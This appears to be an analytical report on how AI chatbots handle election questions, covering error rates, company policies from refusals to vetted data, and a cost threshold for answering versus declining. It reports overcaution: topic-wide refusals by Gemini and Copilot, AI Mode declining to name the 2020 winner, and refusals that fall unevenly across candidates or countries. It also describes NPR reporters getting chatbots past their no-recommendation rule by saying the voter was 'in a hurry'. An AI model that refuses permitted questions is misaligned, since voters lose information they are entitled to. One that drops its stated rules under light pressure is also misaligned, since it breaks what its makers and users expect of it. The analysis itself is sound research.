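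Errors may also lower trust. This can help a voter who catches a chatbot in a mistake and then checks its next answer, but it does harm when the distrust spreads to accurate sources. Only 34% of adults told AP-NORC that they had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in government certifications of election results. A voter who has read a chatbot's false claim that a candidate will be on the ballot could see the missing name as another reason to distrust the election.

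### Other sources also make mistakes

Newspapers, search engines, friends and campaigns also misinform voters. Full Fact's *From AI videos to dodgy bar charts* (2026) reports that the organisation's biggest investigation during the British elections of May 2026 was about party leaflets rather than AI. It found more than a dozen leaflets with misleading or poorly supported claims about how people were likely to vote, many of them in bar charts. Americans don't rate most political sources much above chatbots. In AP-NORC's poll, which measured opinions about accuracy rather than accuracy itself, 16% thought that chatbots' results were always or often based on facts, compared with 18% for media reporting and 12% for each party's campaign messages.

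This is a good objection to the worked estimate, which counts every vote that a chatbot's error changes and ignores the errors voters would have met elsewhere. Suppose the 20,000 people who asked about the race would otherwise have used sources that materially misinformed 8% of them. The chatbots misinform 10%, which is 400 more people, so the estimate of votes changed because of chatbots falls from 100 to 20. If the other sources would have misinformed 12%, the chatbots reduce the number of misinformed voters by 400.

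The comparison also depends on what voters would have done without a chatbot. Velez told the New York Times that most voters are unlikely to spend hours in the county clerk's office, and that AI tools are becoming more accurate. A year earlier, Velez would have advised voters to rely on an internet search instead. Even a chatbot with a fairly high error rate may leave voters better informed if they would otherwise have guessed.

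To find out whether chatbots are more or less accurate than the sources they replace, researchers would need to collect answers to the same questions about the same candidates from chatbots, search engines, local newspapers and voters' friends, and grade them all by the same rules. An audit that found a chatbot wrong 10% of the time wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't measure how often the other sources are wrong.

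Even with equal error rates, the sources would not be equally risky. Friends make many different mistakes, which partly cancel out, whereas one chatbot can give thousands of people the same false answer. Voters also know which party paid for a leaflet and can discount its claims. A newspaper can misinform as many people as a chatbot, but it does so in public. If it falsely reports that Ruiz took a bribe, her campaign will probably see the story that morning and demand a correction. If a chatbot tells 2,000 voters the same thing in private conversations, she may not find out until after the election.

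## What companies do with election questions

A company can keep its chatbot from inventing a bribery scandal about a candidate by stopping it from discussing politicians at all. Google did roughly this with Gemini in 2024. By the midterms of November 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude all answered questions about candidates, and their makers had added official data or links for questions about how to vote. The companies had done much less to check what the chatbots said about candidates.

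### From refusal to open search

Companies handle election questions in six main ways, which run roughly from the most restrictive to the least:

- *Refusal*: the chatbot declines to answer.
- *Links only*: a search product shows its usual list of web pages without an AI-written answer.
- *Redirect*: the chatbot sends the voter to an official or vetted source instead of answering.
- *Answer with a banner*: the model answers, and the app adds a fixed link to a vetted source.
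- *Answer from vetted data*: the chatbot takes its facts from a database that people have checked, such as a list of polling places.
- *Answer from open web search*: the model writes its answer from whatever pages a search returns.

The order is only rough. An answer from vetted data may be more reliable than one with a banner, even though it is lower on the list, because a banner doesn't change what the model writes. Companies also combine these methods. In 2024, Gemini refused election questions and suggested trying Google Search, and in 2026, ChatGPT linked to official sites in its answers from vetted data.

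Much of the vetted data comes from Democracy Works, a US nonprofit that collects voting information from election officials. Its *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* (2026) describes three ways AI companies use the data. Some answer voters directly from it, some send voters to a page such as TurboVote, and some do both. The nonprofit wants voters to get correct facts as early as possible, because some voters give up at each extra click and people rarely click on source links after reading an AI summary. Democracy Works has an interest in this conclusion because it supplies the data, but losing voters at each click is a real weakness of redirects and banners.

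### Filters on names

A company can also block a particular name, whatever the question. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier produced a false story that Hood went to prison for bribery, when he had actually reported the bribery to the authorities. OpenAI probably blocked his name because he complained about the story. Another blocked name was David Mayer, which OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake.

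A filter like this stops a known falsehood from recurring even if the model doesn't improve. But it also blocks true statements and affects everyone with the same name. If OpenAI blocked Ana Ruiz's name, a voter who asked who was running for governor might get an answer that cut off just before her name, which could lose her more votes than the original error.

Companies are more open about filtering names in requests for images. OpenAI (2024) estimated that in the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, Joe Biden, JD Vance and Tim Walz. That filter was meant to prevent deepfakes and did not affect written answers. Microsoft (2026) warns that Copilot may not produce creative content if a request contains certain terms, but does not list the terms.

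### Refusals and redirects in 2024

In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini would restrict its answers on elections. It began with the US and India, which were about to hold elections, and said it was acting out of "an abundance of caution on such an important topic" (Field, *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*). Google later applied similar restrictions to AI Overviews, AI summaries of YouTube live chats, image generation and Gems, which are customised versions of Gemini.

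The restrictions were still in place on election day in November 2024. A user who asked about the election got the message "I can't help with responses on elections and political figures right now", according to Fortune (2024). The mention of political figures suggests that the restrictions also covered questions about a politician's career, even when those questions had nothing to do with voting.

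Microsoft restricted Copilot as well. During the campaign, neither Copilot nor Gemini would say who had won the 2020 presidential election, The Decoder reports. Google said Gemini avoided election results worldwide, and Microsoft said it would send some election questions to its search engine while it improved Copilot. A chatbot is unlikely to get the 2020 result wrong, so both companies were evidently filtering by topic rather than by the chance of a mistake.

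OpenAI mostly redirected users to other sources. From early 2024, ChatGPT sent Americans who asked where or how to vote to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. In May, it began sending people who asked similar questions about the European Parliament election to the parliament's site. ChatGPT directed people to CanIVote.org in about 1 million responses in the month before the US election. On election day and the day after, it encouraged people who asked for results to check news sources such as the Associated Press and Reuters in around 2 million responses.

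These figures show that many people saw the redirects, but not how many voting questions went without one or how many people followed the links. The redirects covered only voting procedure and results, so a voter who asked what a candidate had done got an ordinary answer from the model. OpenAI did try to stop ChatGPT from recommending candidates, even when users asked for a recommendation.

Perplexity, by contrast, invited election questions. Shortly before the vote, it opened an Election Information Hub where users could enter a ZIP code to see the contests and candidates on their ballot, as *Voter's Helper* describes. Democracy Works supplied the data on candidates and ballot measures, and the Associated Press supplied the results for the presidential, Senate and House races.

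### The 2024 European test

Stanusch and colleagues measured how consistently companies applied these restrictions. In mid-2024 they asked Gemini and ChatGPT 20 questions in each of five languages, half about the European Parliament election and half about the US presidential election. ChatGPT answered most of the prompts, but they report that Gemini answered only 2%, which probably means two out of 100.

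They tested Copilot on a larger scale, asking 100 questions in ten languages, twice each. Its filter worked much better in English than in most other languages. Copilot blocked 93% of questions about the European election in English, compared with 23% in Greek, and 96% of questions about the US election in English, compared with 20% in German.

In another test, Stanusch and colleagues changed only the election term in each prompt. Copilot blocked 91% of the prompts with US terms and 71.8% of those with EU terms. In Dutch, the figures were 74% and 39%. A filter this sensitive to wording will miss many questions about the same subject, and a voter might get past it by rephrasing.

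Three months later, Stanusch and colleagues repeated some of the European questions by hand and found by chance that Copilot was blocking far fewer of them. The share it blocked had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. Blocking rates had become more equal across languages, but only because they had dropped so much in the languages where the filter had worked best.

The test measured how often the chatbots answered, not how often they were right, so it can't show how many errors the filters prevented. Safeguards against misuse have generally been found to do little about errors, but Copilot's were an exception. Microsoft promised them after the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur, working with some of the same researchers, showed that the chatbot would help to write propaganda. The filter that followed also blocked ordinary questions from citizens, which prevented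 any mistakes Copilot would have made in answering them.

### Why companies began to answer

By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming more open to questions about the midterms, according to *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026). Better web search is one likely reason. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's answers on elections and breaking news since 2024, partly by searching the web and linking to sources.

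Pressure over political bias is probably another factor. Conservatives had accused AI companies of building models biased against them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to publish their own bias tests. As Tech Policy Press points out, these tests penalize a model for refusing to discuss certain political topics. So a company that prevented errors by refusing more questions would get a worse score for bias. Tech Policy Press doubts that refusals are a sign of bias, and a chatbot that refused every question about every candidate would treat the parties equally.

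### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would display voting information from Democracy Works instead of just sending people to another site. It reported on 20 October that the feature was working across the US and in different languages. Early voting in Texas had begun the day before, so some voters may have cast their ballots too soon to benefit.

The information covers registration, deadlines, voting locations and other requirements, with links to official sources. Democracy Works (2026) says it also gives OpenAI voter identification rules and "ballot information". The data include federal, state, county, municipal and school board elections, but only in jurisdictions with more than 5,000 people. ChatGPT shows live vote counts from the Associated Press in the US and Brazil once the polls have closed.

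Anthropic relies more on the model's own answer. Claude.ai adds a TurboVote banner to answers about voting procedure and the ballot. The sample banner that Anthropic published also warns that Claude's information may be out of date. Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil's elections.

For everything else, Claude depends mainly on web search, which it used for 92% or 95% of Anthropic's election prompts, depending on the model. The prompts covered candidates, voting procedures, polls, dates and key races, but the three examples Anthropic gives are all questions about who is running in the midterms.

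Anthropic does not give separate rates for each topic, so the rate could be much lower on some topics than the overall figures suggest. A question about who has filed to run clearly needs current information, but one about how a candidate voted in 2023 may seem answerable from training data. If Claude skipped the search mostly on questions like the second, its search rate for candidates' records would be well below 92%. The figures also apply only when the user has web search switched on.

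### Google's three products

Google has handled election questions differently across its AI products. In June 2026, Tech Policy Press found that Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, both answered election questions, while ordinary Google searches on elections returned no AI content. Tech Policy Press called keeping AI content out of these searches Google's "old policy". But States United had received AI summaries for such searches in autumn 2025, before the switch to links in February 2026, so Google seems to have dropped the policy and then brought it back.

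Google changed its approach again on 9 September, when Richardson (2026), in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, announced that polling locations, registration deadlines and other official data would appear across Search, including AI Mode and AI Overviews, and in the Gemini app, along with live results from the Associated Press. Democracy Works' *Continuing Our Partnership with Google for the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) adds early voting and ballot drop-off sites to the list, and says the Gemini app would get the information later than Search. Gardner's audit of 63 close races included AI Overviews, so by October they were answering questions about candidates too.

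On the night of 27 October, a week before the midterms, a Bluesky user posted screenshots of Google's AI Mode declining to say whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election (her next race is in 2028) or who had won the presidency in 2020. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that AI Mode referred people to the Federal Election Commission for the 2020 result, but named Trump as the winner in 2016 and 2024. The Gemini app named Biden as the 2020 winner, according to *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* (Katz, 2026).

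Google blamed a "technical gap". It said its systems check answers about recent elections against news articles or Associated Press data, and answers about older ones against historical records. The gap affected answers about 2020 and the 2022 Senate races. AI Mode was naming Biden again by Wednesday evening, less than a day after the first screenshots.

Some critics suspected Google of trying to please Trump, who still denies that he lost. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, suggests a more innocent explanation: the checking step broke, so AI Mode could not verify its answer and sent people elsewhere. This fits the Murkowski case, since she last ran in 2022. It doesn't explain why journalists who connected through Canada, France or Taiwan got a direct answer, though Google may run the check only for users in the US. Molloy points out that nobody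 outside Google can tell what happened.

If Molloy's guess is right, the design was sensible, because a redirect is usually better than an unverified claim. But a redirect can mislead people if a chatbot uses it unevenly. AI Mode made no false statement about 2020, but someone who saw it name the winners of 2016 and 2024 and decline to name the winner of 2020 could easily have concluded that the 2020 result was in doubt.

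### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Perplexity

The other large companies have published much less about how their chatbots should answer election questions. Tech Policy Press found no updated election policy from Microsoft in June. Microsoft announced some safeguards in September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but NPR reported in November that the company had not published an updated policy for the midterms.

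Microsoft's general description of Copilot, from August 2026, has no rule for elections. Copilot first runs each question through filters for harmful content, then decides whether to search the web. When it searches, it bases its answer on "high-ranking" pages, which need not be official or accurate. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot may misrepresent even pages with high authority.

Meta's election statement for 2026 covers labels on AI-generated content, political advertising and efforts to disrupt influence campaigns. It does not mention safeguards for Meta AI, the company's chatbot. The usage policy for Meta's Llama models prohibits people from using them to create disinformation, but this rule does not cover the accuracy of the models' own answers.

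xAI, now part of SpaceX, had no clear election policy in June. It had changed Grok in 2024 to direct voters to Vote.gov, but only after five states' election officials complained. Perplexity bans the use of its product for political campaigning. Its election hub, which had offered vetted information about candidates in 2024, was no longer active.

A company with no published policy may still have given its chatbot instructions about elections. But voters can't know what those instructions are, and auditors can't check whether the chatbot follows them.

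### Which questions the measures cover

Even at the three companies with detailed policies, most of the vetted data cover how to vote and who won. The table shows what a voter could expect in the last two weeks before the midterms or, for results, after the polls closed.

| Question | ChatGPT | Claude | Google's AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do I vote? | Democracy Works data and official links | Model's answer plus TurboVote banner | Official data |
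| Who won the election? | Associated Press count | Usually web search | Associated Press results |
| Who is running for governor? | Web search, perhaps with ballot data | Usually web search, perhaps with the banner | Web search, perhaps with a check against news reports |
| How did Ruiz vote on school funding? | Model or web search | Model or web search | Model or web search |

The third row is uncertain because the companies describe their measures only briefly. Democracy Works can supply data on candidates, as it did for Perplexity's hub, but OpenAI mentions only voting requirements when it describes what ChatGPT displays. Google's check seems to cover some questions about who is running. Otherwise, AI Mode would probably have answered the question about Murkowski.

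The last row covers most of the errors that could damage a candidate. None of the three companies' announcements mentions a vetted source for claims about a candidate's record or conduct. Such a source would be fairly easy to build for members of Congress but harder for first-time candidates, because of the same lack of records that auditors face.

The measures also have gaps in the areas they cover. Democracy Works' data doesn't include voters in the smallest towns. People who use another company's app built on GPT or Claude may not see the displays and banners, which OpenAI and Anthropic describe as features of ChatGPT and Claude.ai. Developers can add polling places to their apps using free data from Google's Civic Information API, but nothing requires them to.

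The October results in Gardner's audit partly fit the idea that vetted data reduces errors about voting. Claude, which had only a banner, and Copilot, which had announced no vetted data, did much worse on voting questions than the other five products. But those five included Perplexity, whose hub had been inactive in June, and ChatGPT, whose data may have arrived too late to affect most of its answers. The researchers also ran part of the audit through an API, where the vetted data may not have appeared. Differences between the models and their search tools could explain the whole pattern.

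### How the limits hold in use

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their chatbots should not push users towards a political view, and an easy way to test this is to ask the chatbots for a recommendation. For a story published on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, NPR asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini whom to vote for in New York's races for governor, attorney general, comptroller, state senate and state assembly.

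NPR's reporters posed as three voters: a liberal in Brooklyn who cared about abortion rights, an independent in Brooklyn who cared about the cost of living, and a conservative in western New York who opposed gun regulations. All five chatbots declined at first. The reporters got around most of the refusals by saying the voter was "in a hurry". After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had listed candidates to consider, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story.

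The four chatbots gave lists to both the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent, so 8 of the 15 combinations of chatbot and voter ended in a list. The issues probably explain the difference. Abortion and guns divide the parties clearly, so a chatbot can easily match those voters to candidates, while nearly every candidate promises to do something about the cost of living.

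Grok first said "I can't and won't tell you whom to vote for", then answered a follow-up with "a simple, quick list". Tim Chambers, who reviewed the transcripts for NPR and worked on the audit that Gardner reported, said the research team calls such responses "leaky refusals". Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center argued that if companies have a rule against recommending candidates, it "has to work every time".

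OpenAI objected that the test set out to get a particular response and "is not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". The first part is true, since the reporters kept going after a refusal. But they did little more than ask again and say they were in a hurry, as voters sometimes are. OpenAI's stated aim in 2024 was that ChatGPT would not recommend candidates even when users asked explicitly.

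Anthropic replied that Claude's two lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. This defense has some merit, because telling a voter which candidates oppose new gun laws is closer to informing than to endorsing. But the difference is small. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Claude held back at first with Mia Taylor, the Los Angeles voter. After she made her question more specific, it told her to choose Karen Bass over Nithya Raman, a city council member, which is plainly a recommendation.

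Anthropic also said it had recently updated Claude's default instructions to improve its responses to requests for voting advice. In a sample from 21 to 27 September, such requests appeared in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. The share of voters who make them could be higher, because someone who uses Claude every day for work may ask about the ballot only once. That one conversation could decide several of their votes. The sample also came from more than five weeks before the election, when many people had not yet looked at their ballots.

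NPR's test was small and provides little evidence of how often voters get lists like these. It also did not measure whether the chatbots described the candidates correctly. The quality of a list for a voter who opposes gun regulations depends on the accuracy of the chatbot's claims about each candidate's position on guns, and in a state assembly race those claims may come from a single campaign page.

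## When a model should answer and when it should decline

When a chatbot can find only one campaign page about a state assembly candidate, it can answer from that page, fill the gaps with guesses, or refer the voter to another source. The best choice depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how useful the alternative is.

### The break-even point

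Let a correct answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost k, and let a redirect be worth r. If p is the chance that the answer would be right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)k on average. That is more than r when

p > (r + k)/(1 + k)

Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a correct one does good (k = 3), and a redirect is worth a fifth of a correct answer (r = 0.2) because few voters follow the link. The threshold is then 3.2/4, or 0.80. A chatbot with an 85% chance of being right should answer, since its answer is worth 0.40 on average. At 75%, the answer is worth nothing on average, so the redirect is better. If a mistake could make someone lose their vote, k might be 9, and the threshold would rise to 9.2/10, or 0.92.

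A better redirect also raises the threshold. If the link leads straight to the right official page and most voters follow it, r might be 0.8, and the threshold for k = 3 becomes 0.95. A worse redirect lowers it, and r is negative if the voter ends up with a source that does more harm than good.

Kalai and colleagues propose the same rule, with r set to zero, for the tests that companies use to compare models. Each question would include a confidence threshold, t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is therefore 1 at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 at a threshold of 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) The rule for elections is slightly stricter because a redirect earns some credit, which raises the threshold from 0.75 to 0.80 when k = 3.

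Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but they call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the product and its users. They argue that a test can use even a somewhat arbitrary threshold, as long as the question states it. A company that answers voters can't avoid judging the harm so easily. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right, a company that sets the penalty k at 3 should give it, and a company that sets k at 9 should not. No accuracy test can settle which company is right, because they disagree about how bad a mistake is.

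### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as known, but a chatbot can only estimate it, and models are often overconfident. Suppose k is 9 and a model answers whenever it estimates p at 95%, but only 80% of those answers are right. Each answer is then worth −1.0 on average, so redirecting every time would have been better. A company could instead estimate p by auditing answers to similar questions. That works for common questions about voting, but hardly anyone has audited answers about low-profile candidates.

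The formula also leaves out the harm to the politician. A false bribery story may do very little harm to a reader but end Ana Ruiz's career. Adding her loss to k is easy, but it assumes that small benefits to many readers can make up for a large harm to someone who never used the chatbot, which not everyone would accept.

An answer with several claims can fail the threshold even when each claim passes. With k = 9, the threshold is 92%, so ten independent claims that each have a 98% chance of being right all pass, but the chance that the whole answer is right is only 82%. If the harm comes from particular claims, it makes more sense to apply the threshold to each one and leave out those that fail.

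### Four questions

The table applies the formula to four questions a voter might ask about the governor's race. The values of k are only illustrative, and r is 0.2 throughout.

| Question | k | Threshold | Rough value of p |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is the election? | 9 | 0.92 | About 0.99 |
| Who are all the candidates? | 3 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| How did Ruiz vote on school funding? | 3 | 0.80 | Between 0.64 and 0.95 |
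| Has anyone charged Ruiz with a crime? | 39 | 0.98 | Unknown |

A chatbot should give the election date. States United found no factual errors in its early 2026 round, which included questions about primary and general election dates. A redirect also works unusually well here, because the state's website gives the date in one line. If the redirect's value, r, is 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.98 and the answer barely meets it, but a chatbot can give both the date and the link. Other voting questions are riskier. In ISD's audit, 12% of English answers to ordinary questions were outdated or inaccurate, which puts the chance of a correct answer, p, at 0.88 at best, below the threshold of 0.92.

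For the list of candidates, p is 0.11 because 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists for governor were incomplete. That is too low to justify answering even if a wrong answer did no harm, since the threshold would still be 0.20. But the people ChatGPT named were real candidates, so if it adds that others may be running, the answer is less useful but no longer wrong. If such a list is worth 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold becomes (0.2 + 3)/(0.5 + 3), or about 0.91, and a chatbot that names only real candidates passes it.

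No audit has measured p, the chance that an answer is correct, for voting records, and the nearest figures lead to opposite advice. The 36% error rate Forum AI found for election answers gives a p of 0.64, so the chatbot should decline. Gardner's 5.1% gives 0.95, so it should answer. For voting records, p probably varies by politician. A senator's votes are online in a standard format, while a county commissioner's may exist only in scanned minutes. A company would do better to check whether an accessible record exists than to set one rule for all voting records.

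The question about a crime has a high k because a false accusation could ruin Ruiz. A false "no" doesn't harm her, but it misinforms the voter, as Meta AI did when it denied Jair Bolsonaro's conviction. If a false "no" has a k of 3, the chatbot needs to be 98% sure to report a charge but only 80% sure to say it found none. Most candidates have never faced criminal charges, so "I found no record of charges" will usually be true, though the chatbot should not turn this into "Ruiz has never broken the law". A chatbot could easily be more than 98% sure of a conviction by a country's highest court, and refusing to mention it would keep an important fact from voters.

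### The argument for refusing

Companies that blocked whole topics in 2024 did not publish a full argument for doing so, but a reasonable version would be:

1. Chatbots sometimes give false answers about elections and politicians, and voters can't easily tell which answers are false.
2. Shortly before an election, some of these errors do harm that nobody can repair in time.
3. A voter who gets a refusal can find the same facts in a more reliable place at little cost.
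4. A company should not offer a risky answer when a safer alternative serves the voter about as well.
5. So chatbots should decline questions about elections and politicians.

There is plenty of evidence that chatbots make such errors. In the AI Democracy Projects' test, most of the wrong advice about Nevada was that voters could not register in the last weeks before the election. The state has had same-day registration since 2019, according to PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*. The wrong advice could have kept a new resident from voting.

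An average error rate is a poor reason to refuse every question, because it overstates the chance of error on the date of an election and probably understates it on the criminal record of a little-known candidate. Defenders of refusal could argue that companies find it much easier to filter a topic than to estimate the chance of error on each question. That argument was good when chatbots answered mostly from old training data, but it is weaker now that they usually search the web before answering questions about current races, because a company can at least check whether the search found an official source.

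An uninformed vote is as final as a missed deadline. If Ruiz's supporters would have chosen Joan Pike after learning about her record, a chatbot that declined to describe it has contributed to a mistake they can't undo. A journalist can take a screenshot of a false answer, but the effects of a refusal are hard to see, so companies have a reason to prefer refusals even where answers would serve voters better.

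The case for declining to answer depends most on whether voters can easily get the facts elsewhere. They can easily look up an election date, but there may be no reliable source on a school-board candidate. Chatbots also make the most errors about such candidates, so declining prevents the most falsehoods in the same races where it leaves voters with the least information.

Some people would defend refusal even if voters can't find the facts, because they think a company is more responsible for a falsehood it publishes than for a truth it withholds, just as most people judge lying more harshly than silence. This argument is fairly convincing for criminal allegations, where a false answer harms a politician who had no say in whether the chatbot answered. It is less convincing for voting rules, since the same voter gains from a correct answer and loses from a wrong one, and would presumably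 want whichever policy is better on average.

### The argument for answering

The opposing argument is that people who ask chatbots about politics learn more than they would otherwise and pick up too few errors to cancel this benefit, so chatbots should answer by default and decline only below the threshold. Experiments can test the argument's central claim.

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked 1,147 UK residents how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each participant then researched two of these topics with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the statements again.

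Researching a topic increased belief in the true statements and reduced belief in the false ones, by almost the same amount whether people used a chatbot or a search engine. In the statistical model, the effect of researching a topic was 0.26, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02 (with a range of −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users. In further trials with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to support participants' existing beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side made no measurable difference.

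*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that widespread concerns about chatbots and politics may be "somewhat exaggerated". Most of its researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and one works at Anthropic. This conclusion seems fair for well-documented issues like climate change. But the trials did not ask about candidates, and a chatbot that is reliable on immigration policy could still invent a scandal about a councillor. Most of the chatbots also predate web search as a standard feature, which could make newer ones better or worse.

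The main result also helps the case for refusing. If chatbots and search engines teach people equally well, a voter who meets a refusal and searches instead loses about two minutes. Voters who give up lose more. *AI chatbots and political learning*, by Taylor and Richey, reports two US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, that included a similar group with no internet resources. People who used ChatGPT learned more than that group and about as much as people who used Google.

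*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, more directly compares answering voters' questions with sending them to an official source. In October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,463 Californians and assigned each of them one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half received the relevant part of the state's official voter guide. The other half used a chatbot that drew its answers only from the guide. Everyone then took a quiz with two basic questions, whose answers were near the start of the text, and three in-depth ones.

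The guide's readers got 24.3% of the in-depth questions wrong, and BallotBot's users got 10.6% wrong. BallotBot's users were also about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. On the basic questions the two groups did equally well, but BallotBot's users took about five seconds longer per question. This fits the four examples above. Sending voters to an official page works well for a date but much less well for a detail buried in a long document.

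The experiment probably overstates how much a redirect helps voters. Participants had the guide open beside the quiz and earned 20 cents for each correct answer, while a voter who gets a link has to open it and isn't paid to read it. On the other hand, the experiment shows that chatbots do well with a vetted guide, but not that they do well with web search results, and it did not cover candidates. The benefit also faded, and a week later, without access to either source, the two groups scored the same. Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted. But whether the knowledge lasts may not matter much for a voter who fills out a postal ballot with the chatbot open.

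### What happens after a refusal

Nobody seems to have measured where voters go when a chatbot declines to answer. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of people's conversations with chatbots, suggests that chatbots receive requests that might otherwise have gone to search engines, government websites, other people "or nowhere at all". The value of redirecting voters to another source depends on how many would go to each of these and how many would look no further.

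Some voters whom a chatbot turns away will probably try another, which may be less careful. Grok, for example, had a 43% error rate in Forum AI's tests. If k is 3 and every voter whom ChatGPT turned away asked Grok, ChatGPT's refusal would be worth 0.57 − 0.43 × 3, or −0.72. The threshold for ChatGPT to answer would then fall from 0.80 to 0.57. A cautious company can therefore make voters worse off by declining a question that its competitors answer badly.

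People who find politics difficult may lose the most when a chatbot declines to answer. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot that helps voters compare political positions. Participants with fairly low confidence in their political abilities were among the most likely to report learning a lot. These gains were self-reported, and people who already liked AI also reported larger ones. But the BallotBot experiment offers similar evidence. Among participants who had seen their quiz scores, those who knew little about the measure beforehand asked for about 47 cents to answer another question with the guide and about 6 cents less with BallotBot, which suggests the chatbot made the work feel easier.

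The quality of the redirect matters too. When Google replaced its AI summaries with links in February 2026, the average number of links per answer in States United's test rose from 3.7 to 9.6. But the share of answers that recommended a state's official election site fell from 55.6% to zero, because the answers no longer included text that could recommend one. ChatGPT did better when it clearly lacked the information to answer. It mentioned the official site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place and in 33.6% of its answers to other questions.

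A refusal can also leave a well-established fact unconfirmed, as when Google's AI Mode declined to name the winner of the 2020 election. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) reports a more troubling case, in which Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini, consistently refused questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian, even when Google Search had the information. The refusals generally matched what leaks had revealed of the Russian authorities' censorship guidelines. Google may have meant only to avoid mistakes on a sensitive subject, but Bard withheld from Russian speakers the kind of information a censor would have wanted withheld.

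### Refusals that fall unevenly on candidates

A model can also decline to answer about one candidate but not another. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used the answers that Cen and colleagues had collected almost daily during the 2024 campaign. One prompt asked models to predict what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, declined for Kamala Harris but answered for Donald Trump. The stated reason was often that it aimed "to avoid making partisan predictions".

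This is weaker evidence of unfairness than it sounds. Answering the question required a forecast, not a fact about either candidate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 gave no usable answer for either one. Parikh and colleagues suspect that the companies had added safeguards against election predictions, but that wouldn't explain why Haiku treated the two candidates differently. It is also unclear whether Harris lost anything. All nine models that did answer overestimated her popularity, so Haiku may have avoided giving voters an inflated estimate. Still, the case shows that a model can apply a seemingly neutral rule to one candidate and not to their opponent.

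Refusals also vary by country. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, analysed 14 models' replies to requests to "Tell me about" one of 2,371 political figures. About 3.3% were refusals. Gemini with its default filters refused most often about people from the US and other rich countries, while two Chinese models refused more often about Chinese figures and two Russian models about Russian ones. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026), Copilot refused 20% of prompts about the 2024 European Parliament election and none about the US presidential election. Such differences leave some electorates with less information than others, though they don't favour one candidate over a rival in the same race.

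Even a perfectly calibrated model would treat candidates unevenly if it followed the threshold. Suppose it has a 95% chance of being right about Ruiz, who has been state treasurer for years, and a 70% chance of being right about Pike, who entered the race last month. With a threshold of 80%, it describes Ruiz and declines to describe Pike. Each decision is correct by the formula, but together they help the better-known candidate. Noels and colleagues recorded some refusals of this kind, in which the model replied that it did not know the person.

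A model should give every candidate in a race the same short list of facts, such as current job, offices held and main policies, and state where the search found nothing. Pike would still get a thinner description than Ruiz, but voters would at least know that she was running and that the gaps reflected a lack of sources. A company could instead require the model to describe either every candidate or none, but then one obscure candidate would be enough to keep it from describing any of them, and in a race like California's, with 61 candidates, it would never answer.

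### Why some companies count refusals as bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists unjustified refusals as one of five kinds of political bias. The others are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, and covering only one side. OpenAI tested its models with about 500 questions, which covered each of 100 topics from five political positions, and found that refusals were rare.

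Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that a model interferes with users' ability to make up their own minds if it argues for one side's view but declines to argue for the other's. Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same kind of help from opposite political positions. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, Llama 4 refused 9%, and Grok 4 almost never refused.

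*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) offers evidence that refusals can depend on who is asking. Researchers asked six AI systems for a position on abortion. Grok refused all users about equally, but GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives significantly more often than other users. A conservative who noticed this would have good reason to call it bias.

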